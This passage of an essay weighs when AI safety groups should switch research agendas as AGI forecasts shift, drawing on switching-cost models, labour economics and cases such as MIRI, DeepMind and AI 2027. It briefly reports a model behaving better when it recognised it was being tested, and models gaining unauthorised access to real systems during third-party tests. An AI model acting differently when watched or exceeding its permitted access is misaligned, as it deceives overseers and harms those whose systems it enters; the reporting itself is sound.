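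These rules perform better under ordinary conditions. Using electricity records from 114 apartments and New York prices, Zhai and colleagues found that their rule saved households 14.6 per cent on average, compared with 16.2 per cent for perfect hindsight. In tests on real energy data, *Online Energy Generation Scheduling for Microgrids with Intermittent Energy Sources and Co-Generation* reports savings of 17 per cent with CHASE and 22 per cent with hindsight. But news about AI may reverse more often than electricity use, which follows the seasons.

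The table shows how long a group running the long-timeline programme would wait if its estimate stayed the same. The last column assumes the running total starts at the bottom of its range.

| Probability of short timelines | Yearly loss from staying, in team-years | Wait before a one-way pivot | Wait under the two-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 70% | 0.2 | 15 months | 2.5 years |
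| 80% | 0.3 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 100% | 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months |

At 70 per cent, the group would pivot at once under the cost-based band. A group that trusts its estimate and has a fair idea of how volatile it is should use the band, because CHASE ignores volatility and can delay a pivot for years. CHASE is more attractive to a group that has no idea how its estimate will behave.

Switching at random lowers the guaranteed ratio for two states from three to two. Few organisations would choose an agenda at random, but moving gradually may give them a similar benefit. Zhai and colleagues prove their result by imagining a customer who can be partly on each plan, and *Online Convex Optimization with Switching Cost with Only One Single Gradient Evaluation* (2025) reports that two is also the best possible ratio for gradual movement along one dimension. A group of twelve that moves a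 few researchers at a time could therefore have a better worst case than one that moves everybody at once. This assumes that the switching cost is proportional to the number of people who move, which is doubtful if even two researchers need their own manager and software.

### Replaying the rules on a real forecast

Suppose a group runs a long-timeline programme if Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder is after the start of 2029, and a short-timeline programme if it is before. In December 2025 his median was late 2029, and in the AI Futures Project's next update it was mid-2028. The group would have had to pivot within about four months.

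If the triggers are 18 months either side of the cut-off, at July 2027 and July 2030, both forecasts stay inside the band and the group keeps its programme. If they are only six months either side, at July 2028 and July 2029, the decision would depend on which month "mid-2028" meant.

Smoothing by averaging the two most recent forecasts would have delayed the pivot. The average of the December and spring forecasts is early 2029, which is after the cut-off. The average would have fallen before the cut-off only with the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, which moved the dates slightly earlier again. Under a 12-month dwell time, a group that adopted the long-timeline programme in December 2025 would have to keep it until December 2026. If the later forecasts are right, that group is spending most of a year on the wrong programme, and so is a group with wide triggers that began on the long-timeline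 side.

The band works less well on another of Kokotajlo's forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his medians for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median was 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 in August and December 2030 in January 2026. By April 2026 it had moved about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2029.

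A group that started on the short-timeline programme and used the single cut-off would have pivoted once, in August 2025. It would not have switched back, because a median of mid-2029 is still later than the cut-off at the start of 2029. With triggers at July 2027 and July 2030, the group would also have pivoted once, but not until January 2026, and the median moved back inside the band within three months. On this series, the band prevented no pivots and delayed the group's one pivot until the median was close to its peak.

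### Where the comparison with a thermostat fails

A thermostat measures the current temperature, which anyone can check with a better thermometer. A forecast is about an event that has not happened, and forecasters may change how they define that event between updates. A room that has been cooling for an hour will probably keep cooling, but if a rational forecast has been getting earlier, that trend does not make it more likely to get earlier again. A group therefore gains nothing by waiting to see whether a trend in a good forecast continues.

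Heating changes the temperature that the thermostat measures. The room warms until the boiler stops, then cools until it starts again, so the signal keeps crossing the deadband. But one small group changing its agenda does not move an AGI forecast, so after a pivot the forecast may stay beyond the trigger for years or never come back.

A safety group can lose the benefit of a pivot by waiting, whereas a thermostat has no deadline because a room that warms up an hour late is still worth heating. Suppose a group at 70 per cent has two years left in which its work can matter. Pivoting today would gain 0.2 team-years a year, or 0.4 in total, against a switching cost of 0.25. If the group follows the ski-rental rule, it will wait 15 months and then pivot with nine months left, gaining only 0.15. By then it would do better to stay where it is, so a group that knows its deadline should check whether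 a pivot can still gain more than the switching cost before it lets the losses build up.

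## Changing a research agenda and what carries over

In the team-year model, an agenda pivot loses 0.25 team-years in each direction, but that figure is a guess. A group can improve on it by estimating each part of the loss separately and looking at organisations that have changed their agendas and explained why.

### The parts of the cost

Suppose a team of eight drops a mathematical theory and starts designing safety tests. For this team, a loss of 0.25 team-years is 24 researcher-months. The table uses invented figures to show how the loss might add up.

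| Part of the cost | Researcher-months lost on leaving | What happens while the old agenda is idle | Cheap ways to limit the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low output while people learn | 16 | They forget the old work and must relearn it | Write up methods before leaving |
| Unfinished projects | 4 | Other groups may publish first | Finish what is nearly done, publish notes on the rest |
| Code and tools | 3 | Old code stops running as other software changes | Release it publicly, test it now and then |
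| Funders' expectations | 1 | Funders commit their money elsewhere | Consult them before the change |
| Tacit knowledge | 0 | It fades, or leaves with the people who have it | Keep one person on the subject part-time |
| Collaborators | 0 | They find other partners | Stay in touch, share drafts |

The largest loss comes from eight people working at half their usual output for four months. Dropping an unfinished project loses only what the team could still gain by finishing it. A paper that needs two more researcher-months of work and would be worth six adds four to the total loss.

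Tacit knowledge is what researchers know how to do but have not written down, such as sensing early that a proof will fail. A team still has this knowledge and its collaborators on the day it pivots. Losing them later sets the team back only if it returns to its old agenda.

Written notes are probably the best protection. If one month of writing would save eight months of relearning, the notes are worth writing when the chance of ever going back is above one in eight. Keeping old code in working order is harder to justify. If upkeep takes a tenth of one person's time, or 1.2 researcher-months a year, and would save three months on a return, it is worthwhile only when the chance of returning is at least 40 per cent each year.

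### MIRI's move from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, spent most of its history on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. From 2013 it concentrated on Agent Foundations, the mathematical study of how intelligent agents reason and decide. In 2017 it turned to research that involved more engineering. By December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, had concluded that the newer work had "largely failed", and MIRI began to scale back its alignment research while it looked for a better plan.

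MIRI settled on a new strategy in 2023. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

Harlan Stewart gave two reasons in MIRI's newsletter that April. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. Much of the new hope came from events in 2023. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* had drawn a large audience, the heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement on the risk of extinction, and senators had invited Bourgon to a forum on AI risk.

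A change in timelines played a smaller part. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, but MIRI already thought powerful AI might be close. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast put AGI nine years away. Timelines still mattered, because research can be "too slow" only relative to a date. If MIRI had expected to have fifty years, the same results would have given it a much weaker case for lowering the priority of research.

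One staff member disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term was research and that it should direct more of its technical work towards safety standards and regulation. That would have kept more of the researchers' existing knowledge in use.

MIRI's Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers, according to MIRI's newsletter that month (MIRI, 2024). Leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it a separate group with its own restricted funding within MIRI's legal and financial structure, but MIRI decided that parting ways made the most sense. It kept a smaller amount of alignment research and built two new teams, one for communications and one for technical governance (research on how regulation and international agreements could work in practice). The governance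 team had two members in April and aimed to have five to eight by the end of the year. MIRI also started work on a book, a new website and an online reference guide.

The change took up time for both MIRI and Abram Demski, who had been on its Agent Foundations team. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the decision process and then on looking for grants and jobs. When the forum user Roko asked what MIRI had been doing for the past 12 months, a member of its communications team replied that making the shift was "a lot of why 2024 looked quieter, from the outside, than 2023".

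At the end of the year a reader complained that MIRI's review gave barely any details of its work. A staff member agreed it was light on details, and explained that MIRI had put much of the year's energy into "revving up", which meant hiring, starting new teams, moving to a larger office and working on projects that weren't ready to announce.

If the change took half of MIRI's effort in 2024, which is only a guess, the switching cost was 0.5 team-years, twice the figure in the model. Switching costs of that size in both directions would widen the long-horizon band from 34–66 per cent to 29–71 per cent. The cost would be larger if it included the period from late 2020 to 2023, when MIRI was winding down old research without a settled replacement. But publishing little in a year does not mean that the year's effort was lost to the change, since a book takes a long time to write regardless of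 any change in strategy.

MIRI also did not know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would pay for communications and policy. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. These reserves allowed it to make the change before it found out. A group with six months of money would have had to persuade its funders first.

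The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, more than two years after MIRI began to change direction. MIRI also held a fundraiser for 2025, its first since 2019. At least one reader pressed it to explain why a donor should choose it over other organisations.

MIRI would now find it hard to restart Agent Foundations because it no longer employs the people who know the work. The wider field has lost less, because much of those researchers' knowledge survives if they continue independently.

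### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind has a team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models compute their answers. In April 2024, the team's two main goals were to apply sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to learn more about how SAEs work. An SAE breaks a model's internal activity into many separate components, in the hope that each will match a concept a person can understand.

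The team then tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical job, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They trained their detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on different data, including new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request. They expected a detector built from a few SAE components to work well on unfamiliar examples, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

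The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity directly. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new data. A detector that used one SAE component could not even fit the training examples. A detector that used about 20 components could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

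Smith and colleagues did not think this result justified a pivot by itself. They gave more weight to its combination with disappointing results from several other groups. They therefore made basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool, partly because SAEs had helped find misleading patterns in the team's own data. They said they might return to basic SAE research if there were an especially important and tractable line of work or significant progress on the main flaws of SAEs.

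By December 2025 the team had made a broader change, described in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up the ambition of completely reverse-engineering AI models and now chose problems by how much solving them would help make AGI safe. It was disappointed with progress on the older goal, and newer models behaved in ways that gave it more useful things to study.

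Timelines were a secondary reason for the change. The team particularly valued work that would pay off within two to five years, but it would have wanted research with quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. Evidence of longer timelines alone would therefore give it little reason to return to its earlier agenda.

Much of the team's skill in working with models' internals carried over. In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model had shown no misbehaviour in the company's existing alignment tests because it had become better at recognising that it was being tested. Interpretability researchers partly suppressed that recognition by changing the model's internal activity, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They used a simple method based on one pair of contrasting prompts, which worked better than the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that many of them had spent years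 developing.

In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) also argued for testing research on objective tasks. This can make later pivots easier. Google DeepMind's team tries to learn within about two weeks whether a new direction is promising and drops it if it isn't, which leaves much less unfinished work than ending a project after two years.

The team also kept the old tools available. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. Outside researchers can use these to continue the work, and the team would not have to start from nothing if SAEs improved.

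### 80,000 Hours and the turn to AGI

Timelines influenced 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, much more directly. It had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, but it also covered subjects such as pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also wanted to influence AGI before laws and norms were in place.

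The change required much more of some programmes than of others. According to 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), its career advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk. Its job board could keep listing jobs outside AI without finding fewer in AI, though it would be more selective about the non-AI jobs. For its writers, an article on another subject would take time from one on AGI, so the organisation planned to publish almost nothing new on unrelated subjects. It left its old articles online and went ahead with a career guide that was nearly finished.

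Keeping the articles preserves information more easily than it preserves an audience. One reader worried that 80,000 Hours was giving up a broad careers service with 13 years of refinement, a strong position in search results and a trusted name, none of which a newer organisation could quickly replace. Staff replied that the main decision was how to use the resources they already had, and added that people who doubted their view of AI could still use the older material.

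80,000 Hours said it would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach again and planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. A reader, untanglerfish, asked for a more specific public commitment, such as returning to the broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030.

After January 2026, 80,000 Hours updated the forecast behind its pivot, replacing "AGI by 2030" in its explanation with "AGI within the next decade". It now considers arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely than arrival by 2030, but it has kept the strategy. This is consistent with a zone of inaction, in which a small change in the forecast doesn't justify switching. Keeping the strategy would also be reasonable without such a zone, because a few extra years do little to weaken the case for preparing people to work on AGI.

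### Whether short-timeline work carries over better

The switching cost of going back depends on how much of the new work would still be useful. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, thought that work for short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work for long timelines tends to transfer less well if AI arrives soon. For example, a group that learns to test today's models may be able to apply its skills to later ones, but a theory that takes 20 years to develop may be no help in an emergency if it is only half finished.

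If Greenblatt is right, the switching cost is higher for a move to short-timeline work than for a move back. A group bears the full cost of the first move, but if timelines then lengthen, it can keep using many of its new skills and tools. The results of its work may also keep more of their value, which separately affects the thresholds by changing how good each programme is.

The table uses the team-year model with a long horizon (ρ = 0.05) and a volatility of 10 points a year. In the last row, the short-timeline programme produces 0.75 team-years a year if timelines are long, instead of 0.5. Its advantage over the long-timeline programme is then 0.75p − 0.25, where p is the probability of short timelines, so the two are equally good when p is 33 per cent instead of 50.

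| Assumption | Cost of starting short-timeline work | Cost of going back | Start at | Stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 66% | 34% |
| New skills carry over | 0.25 | 0.05 | 64% | 37% |
| Old team has dispersed | 0.25 | 0.75 | 69% | 28% |
| New skills and results carry over | 0.25 | 0.05 | 49% | 19% |

Being able to return easily makes only a small difference to when the group should start. If the results also keep their value, the start threshold falls by another 15 points. Greenblatt's argument is therefore much stronger if it is about useful results than if it is only about retraining.

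The recent pivots give mixed support to his view that long-timeline work transfers poorly. MIRI could not easily turn its mathematicians into a communications team, which fits that view. But Google DeepMind's researchers applied skills from an ambitious, long-term project to immediate problems. The similarity between the old and new work may matter more than the timeline each was meant for.

Short-timeline work can also go out of date. Ord points out that nine years before his essay there were no large language models, and that by 2035 the leading companies, the core technology and the politics of AI could all be different. Tests designed for one company's current model might then be worth little. According to Wiblin, Ord agrees that short-timeline work has advantages, such as being more concrete, but still recommends a balanced set of approaches.

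Forethought, which warned against putting off all long-timeline work, agrees that direct work for short timelines can build a research community that later moves on to other problems. But it estimates that efforts to improve the long-term future other than by preventing an AI takeover have the most leverage if AGI is at least ten years away. Greenblatt said he was most sympathetic to a version of this counterargument, but he did not accept it.

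Fundamental science may be the hardest work to resume. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected that asking for results within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, citing Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The commenter feared that the next generation of safety researchers would give up on a deep understanding of intelligence before they knew what they were giving up. Another participant replied that most progress comes from smaller steps, which could substantially reduce the risk from AI.

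If the first commenter is right, returning to old work takes more effort the longer a group has been away, because fewer people remember how to do the work or why it seemed promising. A group that leaves fundamental research for a year might need 0.25 team-years to return. After ten years, it might have to train a new generation of researchers from the previous generation's papers.

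## Hiring, layoffs and keeping researchers through a change of plan

A group that keeps its researchers through a change of plan can return to its old agenda much faster than one that laid them off. In the meantime, it has to pay people whose skills suit the old plan better than the new one. Manufacturers face a similar choice when orders fall, and economists have studied how they make it.

### Labour as a quasi-fixed factor

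In 1962 the economist Walter Oi described labour as a "quasi-fixed factor" of production. An employer can cut its wage bill by cutting hours, but it can't recover what it spent on finding and training each worker. Oi built on an observation that J. M. Clark made in the 1920s. According to *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (2016), Clark noticed that employers tended to keep a core of key staff when demand was slack, because rehiring and training later would cause delays and extra expense.

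Suppose a firm spends $30,000 to hire and train someone who will stay for three years at a salary of $100,000 a year. Ignoring interest, the firm should hire only if it expects them to produce at least $110,000 a year. After training, the $30,000 is sunk, so the firm gains by keeping them as long as they produce more than $100,000 a year. If the expected output is between those two figures, the firm should neither hire nor fire. This range is Dixit's band for a single job, without uncertainty.

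The zone of inaction is wider for workers who need more training, so a firm in a slump has the most reason to lay off its least trained staff. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics places factors of production on a continuum from fixed to variable instead of dividing them into two groups. At a safety organisation, a researcher who has spent five years on one theory would be near the fixed end, and a freelance editor would be near the variable end.

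### How much labour firms hoard

Labour hoarding means keeping more workers than current output requires. Biddle (2014), in *The Genealogy of the Labor Hoarding Concept*, traces the modern idea to the early 1960s, when economists were trying to explain why output per worker rises in booms and falls in recessions. A firm would keep people it had no work for only if hiring, firing or training cost it money.

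*Labor and output over the business cycle* (Fay and Medoff, 1985) provides the best-known direct evidence of labour hoarding, from a survey of managers at 168 US manufacturing plants. *Excess Labor and the Business Cycle* (Fair, 1984) reports the results from a 1983 draft of that paper. In its most recent trough, the typical plant paid for about 8 per cent more blue-collar hours than regular production needed. Some of those hours went on other worthwhile work, which left about 5 per cent as hoarded labour.

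Fair compared the survey's figure of 8 per cent with his own estimates for the whole US private sector. He assumed that firms had no surplus labour when output per paid hour peaked, and drew straight lines between the peaks to estimate how many hours firms needed at other times. On this measure, surplus hours reached 4.5 per cent in late 1980 and 5.5 per cent in early 1982. Fair considered these estimates consistent with the survey, partly because a single plant's slump is usually deeper than the whole economy's. The comparison is a loose test, but the two methods have different weaknesses and there was evidence of hoarding with both.

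In Fair's equations, firms eliminated about 14 per cent of their excess workers each quarter, other things being equal, so halving the excess would take a little over a year. A small safety organisation has less room to adjust gradually. A plant with 1,000 workers can carry a 5 per cent surplus, but one underused researcher in a team of eight is 12.5 per cent of the staff.

### Adjustment in jumps

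Most earlier models assumed that large workforce changes are disproportionately expensive, so firms adjust smoothly. Hamermesh (1988), in *Labor Demand and the Structure of Adjustment Costs*, argued that many of the costs are fixed. For example, training one new worker can take experienced staff away from production for as long as training five.

Hamermesh tested both ideas on monthly data from seven plants of a large US manufacturer between 1983 and 1987. Employment barely moved until output changed a lot, and then it jumped. A model in which employment adjusts in jumps fitted individual plants' data far better than one in which it adjusts smoothly. Its estimates imply that a plant would change its workforce only when the ideal number of workers was roughly 80 per cent above the current number or 45 per cent below it. Plants met smaller increases in demand with overtime and greater effort.

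Hamermesh concluded that the jumps came from the economies of keeping a whole shift or production line intact. The fixed cost probably did not come from recruitment. In the late 1970s about 0.8 per cent of the industry's workers left voluntarily each month, and if the plants kept replacing them, hiring one person can't have been very expensive. A research team can work in the same way. If one member of a four-person safety testing team maintains all the software, dismissing that person may stop the other three from working, so the organisation may do better to keep or close the whole team.

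The jumps in employment nearly disappeared when Hamermesh added the seven plants' figures together. Steady growth in the AI safety field could likewise hide abrupt changes at individual organisations. The data come from one company, and many of the falls in employment were temporary layoffs, so the size of the company's thresholds is a poor guide to those of a research group.

### Why firing costs also slow hiring

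In *Firing Costs and Labour Demand*, Bentolila and Bertola (1990) modelled a firm whose hiring and firing costs are proportional to the number of people it hires or fires. Firing costs made the firm slower to do both, but affected firing more, and slightly raised average employment in the long run. After calibrating the model with realistic values, they argued that high firing costs, slower and more uncertain growth, and fewer voluntary departures could explain some features of employment in the largest European countries after the first oil shock.

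The cost of dismissing a researcher affects decisions to dismiss more than decisions to hire, because a new hire may never be dismissed. Suppose that a dismissal costs a group $60,000 in severance pay and disruption, and that there is a 40 per cent chance it will have to dismiss a new hire. When hiring, the group should count 0.4 × $60,000 = $24,000 as an expected cost, so it should turn down a candidate who would otherwise bring a net gain of $20,000. When it later considers a dismissal, it faces the full $60,000, so it should keep anyone whose continued employment would lose it less than that.

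In Dixit's model, adding an exit cost also moved the exit trigger more than the entry trigger. Some evidence also comes from Italy, where unfair dismissals became more expensive after 1990 for firms with fewer than 15 employees, relative to larger firms. Hiring and departures then both fell at the small firms compared with the large ones.

The effect on hiring grows with the chance of dismissal. If the group in the example thought it had an 80 per cent chance of changing course and dismissing the new researcher, it should include $48,000 in expected dismissal costs when deciding whether to hire. Organisations that expect frequent pivots therefore have the most reason to be careful about permanent hires.

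### A rule for keeping a researcher

Suppose a group moves from theory to safety testing, and one of its theorists is not very good at testing. Let d be the value of the output the group loses each year by keeping the theorist, compared with spending the same salary on someone who suits the new work. T is the number of years until the group either returns to theory or gives it up for good, p is the probability that it returns, and R is the cost of replacing the theorist. The group should keep the theorist if

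dT < pR.

R includes recruitment, the months the post is empty and the lower output of a new hire who is still learning. If R is $250,000 and p is 70 per cent, the right-hand side is $175,000. If d is $100,000, it is worth keeping the theorist through a slack period of up to 1.75 years.

The table gives the longest worthwhile slack period for other inputs, with R still at $250,000.

| Chance of needing the skill again | Loss of $50,000 a year | Loss of $100,000 a year | Loss of $150,000 a year |
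|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 year | 6 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 2.5 years | 15 months | 10 months |
| 70% | 3.5 years | 21 months | 14 months |
| 90% | 4.5 years | 27 months | 18 months |

Severance pay of $50,000 raises the limit in the main example to 2.1 years, since the group avoids that payment if it returns to theory. The limit falls to about 1.5 years if the theorist has a one in five chance of leaving each year anyway. It falls to 16 months if the group has a 30 per cent chance of rehiring the same person for $50,000, which lowers the expected replacement cost to $190,000.

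T counts only the time still to come, because the group can't recover the output it has already lost. A group that always expects the slack period to end in a year would therefore keep the theorist each time it repeated the calculation, however long it had already waited. The ski-rental rule prevents this by setting a limit in advance, so the group would let the theorist go once the accumulated loss reached $175,000.

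### Safety staffing in 2025 and 2026

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical work, and 500 worked in areas such as governance and advocacy. These are rough estimates based largely on staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, and they may miss many people at the large AI companies. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, lists a reliable 2026 headcount as missing information, along with the hiring needs of governance organisations and the supply of leaders.

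New researchers are plentiful, but experienced ones are much harder to find. The review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice the field's estimated workforce a year earlier, although many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, and so hired only people who needed little supervision.

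BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the main difficulty in hiring was finding people who could lead work independently from the start. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 open posts at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6 per cent were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had senior titles. The snapshot is weak evidence about the whole field because it covers only advertised posts at eight organisations.

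The hoarding rule implies that a safety group should usually try harder to keep its senior researchers than its junior ones, because they cost more to replace and the group may be more likely to need them again. Organisations told MATS Research that they expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, as AI took over more of it, and more demand for judgement about which research to pursue.

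Training times vary too. In 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, several respondents said that, except in technical AI research, a course or fellowship could give enough background in AI to someone who is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience. A group can better estimate hiring and training times for its own posts by checking how long its last few vacancies stayed open and how soon the new staff could work unaided.

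High pay at AI companies makes researchers harder to replace. Epoch AI gives rough figures of $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher, $1 million for researchers at the leading companies and over $30 million for a few stars. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher. Few safety researchers will get such an offer, but someone who leaves for an ordinary job at one of these companies may be too expensive to hire back. This is a reason to keep researchers the group doesn't currently need, but the same salaries also make them more likely to leave before the group needs them again, which weakens the case for keeping them.

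The group also needs enough money to last through the slack period. A slack period of 1.75 years is longer than a one-year grant, so a group with annual funding would have to persuade its funder to pay for a skill the group was not fully using. If the funder refused, the group might struggle to find another. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety probably comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving, and cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide.

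### Reassignment

Keeping someone costs less if they can do other useful work. In the survey of manufacturing plants, such work accounted for about three of the eight percentage points of surplus hours. If helping with testing cut the annual loss on the theorist in the example from $100,000 to $30,000, the limit on the slack period would rise from 1.75 years to nearly six years.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a large temporary reassignment of the company's staff. In early April 2026, the security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen Anthropic's defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier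 work, and most had done so by early summer.

If every engineer was away for three months, the company gave up about 37 engineer-years of product work. But it did not have to hire 150 security specialists and then dismiss them, and the engineers already knew its systems. The criteria also gave teams a clear way to return, which makes a temporary move less likely to become permanent through neglect.

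The effort did not cover everything. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in a third party's environment. It later acknowledged that its monitoring work had missed such tests. Managers can quickly reassign people to a problem, but they first have to identify the right one.

Small organisations have fewer people to move, and their staff's skills may be further from those the new plan needs. A product engineer can learn security work more easily than a mathematician can learn public relations, and MIRI parted with its mathematicians when it turned to policy and communications. Even at AI companies, reassignment depends on related skills. MATS Research found that these companies fill many jobs that involve putting safety research into practice with their own engineers, who already know the code and production standards.

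### Fixed-term posts, fellowships and generalists

A fixed-term contract ends without a dismissal, so it makes a hiring pivot easier to reverse. If going back then takes 0.1 team-years instead of 0.5, the band in the long-horizon model narrows from 29–71 per cent to 34–68 per cent. The employee bears more of the risk and may want higher pay. In the earlier example, a permanent post had an expected dismissal cost of $24,000, so the group could offer up to $12,000 a year extra on a two-year contract without being worse off. But the employee may start looking for another job well before the contract ends. If the group needs the skill again afterwards, it bears the full cost of replacing them, so these posts suit work that other people could easily take over.

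Fellowships let an organisation see how someone works before offering a permanent job, and shrink the next cohort if its plans change. The people MATS Research interviewed said three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who did well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week work trials instead. These would let organisations assess four to five times as many candidates, but the candidates would produce less research.

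Each fellow also needs a mentor, and experienced mentors are scarce. If a senior researcher whose time is worth $300,000 a year spends a fifth of it on one fellow for three months, the mentoring costs $15,000. An organisation that hires one fellow in four then spends $60,000 of senior time per hire, though it may also get useful research from the other three.

A generalist loses less output than a specialist when the plan changes. Suppose a specialist produces 100 units a year on a programme that suits them and 50 on one that doesn't, while a generalist produces 85 on either. The generalist is the better hire if the organisation expects to spend more than 30 per cent of the time on the programme that doesn't suit the specialist. Below that, the output lost while the specialist's programme is running exceeds the output saved when the plan changes.

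Good generalists can be hard to replace too. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many generalist posts seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. Roles such as programme management usually require knowledge of the field, and candidates for senior operations posts tend to have either the experience or the commitment to AI safety, but rarely both. An organisation that lays off an experienced operations manager because the job looks easy to fill could therefore greatly underestimate R.

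## Public warnings and the cost of withdrawing them

An organisation can issue a public warning with a report, a website and a few interviews. Withdrawing it is harder, because other people will have acted on it. An official who used the warning's forecast date to argue for a bill has to face the colleagues who opposed the bill. Journalists may find the retraction a better story than the original warning. Donors who paid for an emergency campaign may not want to pay for a slower one, and staff who left other jobs because they thought time was short may regret leaving.

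### The exit cost and the first claim

In the advocacy example, the group lost 0.05 team-years by issuing a warning and 0.75 by withdrawing it. The table changes the loss from withdrawal and keeps the other inputs of the long-horizon case.

| Cost of withdrawing the warning | Issue it at | Withdraw it at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 team-years | 59% | 41% |
| 0.25 team-years | 63% | 36% |
| 0.75 team-years | 67% | 29% |

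A higher cost of withdrawal raises the threshold for making the first claim by 8 points, because the group has to allow for the chance that it will need to retract. If the work can matter for only about two more years, the same increase in cost raises the threshold by 2 points.

The exit trigger moves further, from 41 to 29 per cent, and here following the model can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a group has announced that powerful AI will probably arrive within five years, and its estimate then falls to 35 per cent. The estimate is still inside the group's band, so the group has reason to continue its campaign. But it no longer believes its claim and shouldn't keep making it. The model includes only the group's own losses, not those of people who are making plans based on the claim.

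Keeping quiet can also be worse for the group itself. If a correction today would lose the group 0.25 team-years, and a journalist's later discovery that its leaders had privately changed their minds would lose it 1 team-year, silence has the higher expected loss when the chance of discovery is above 25 per cent.

### How *AI 2027* became a prediction

The best-documented case is *AI 2027*. According to the AI Futures Project, its authors began the first draft in January 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028. One author later explained that changing the nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work, and that the others thought 2027 plausible enough. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on a contributor's blog, Astral Codex Ten, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

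The scenario's year was closer to a mode, the most likely year, than to a median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 13 per cent in 2029, with the remaining 49 per cent spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the forecaster gives an 82 per cent chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027.

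The scenario's details were even less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the authors tried to choose the most likely course for the main events but then had to fill in many details. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals that the scenario's AIs develop.

Readers missed much of this. A *New York Times* column, reprinted in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), opened with "The year is 2027" and described Chinese spies and deceptive AI systems before explaining that these were scenarios. A vivid story with a date also drew a large audience. According to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's review of the reaction, within weeks almost a million people had visited the website, 166,000 had watched one long interview, and team members had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

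One MIRI researcher predicted the backlash in 2025. He expected people to look back on the scenario as too fast, because real events would include delays that nobody writing a single story could foresee. He wished the authors had said so more prominently than in places such as a footnote.

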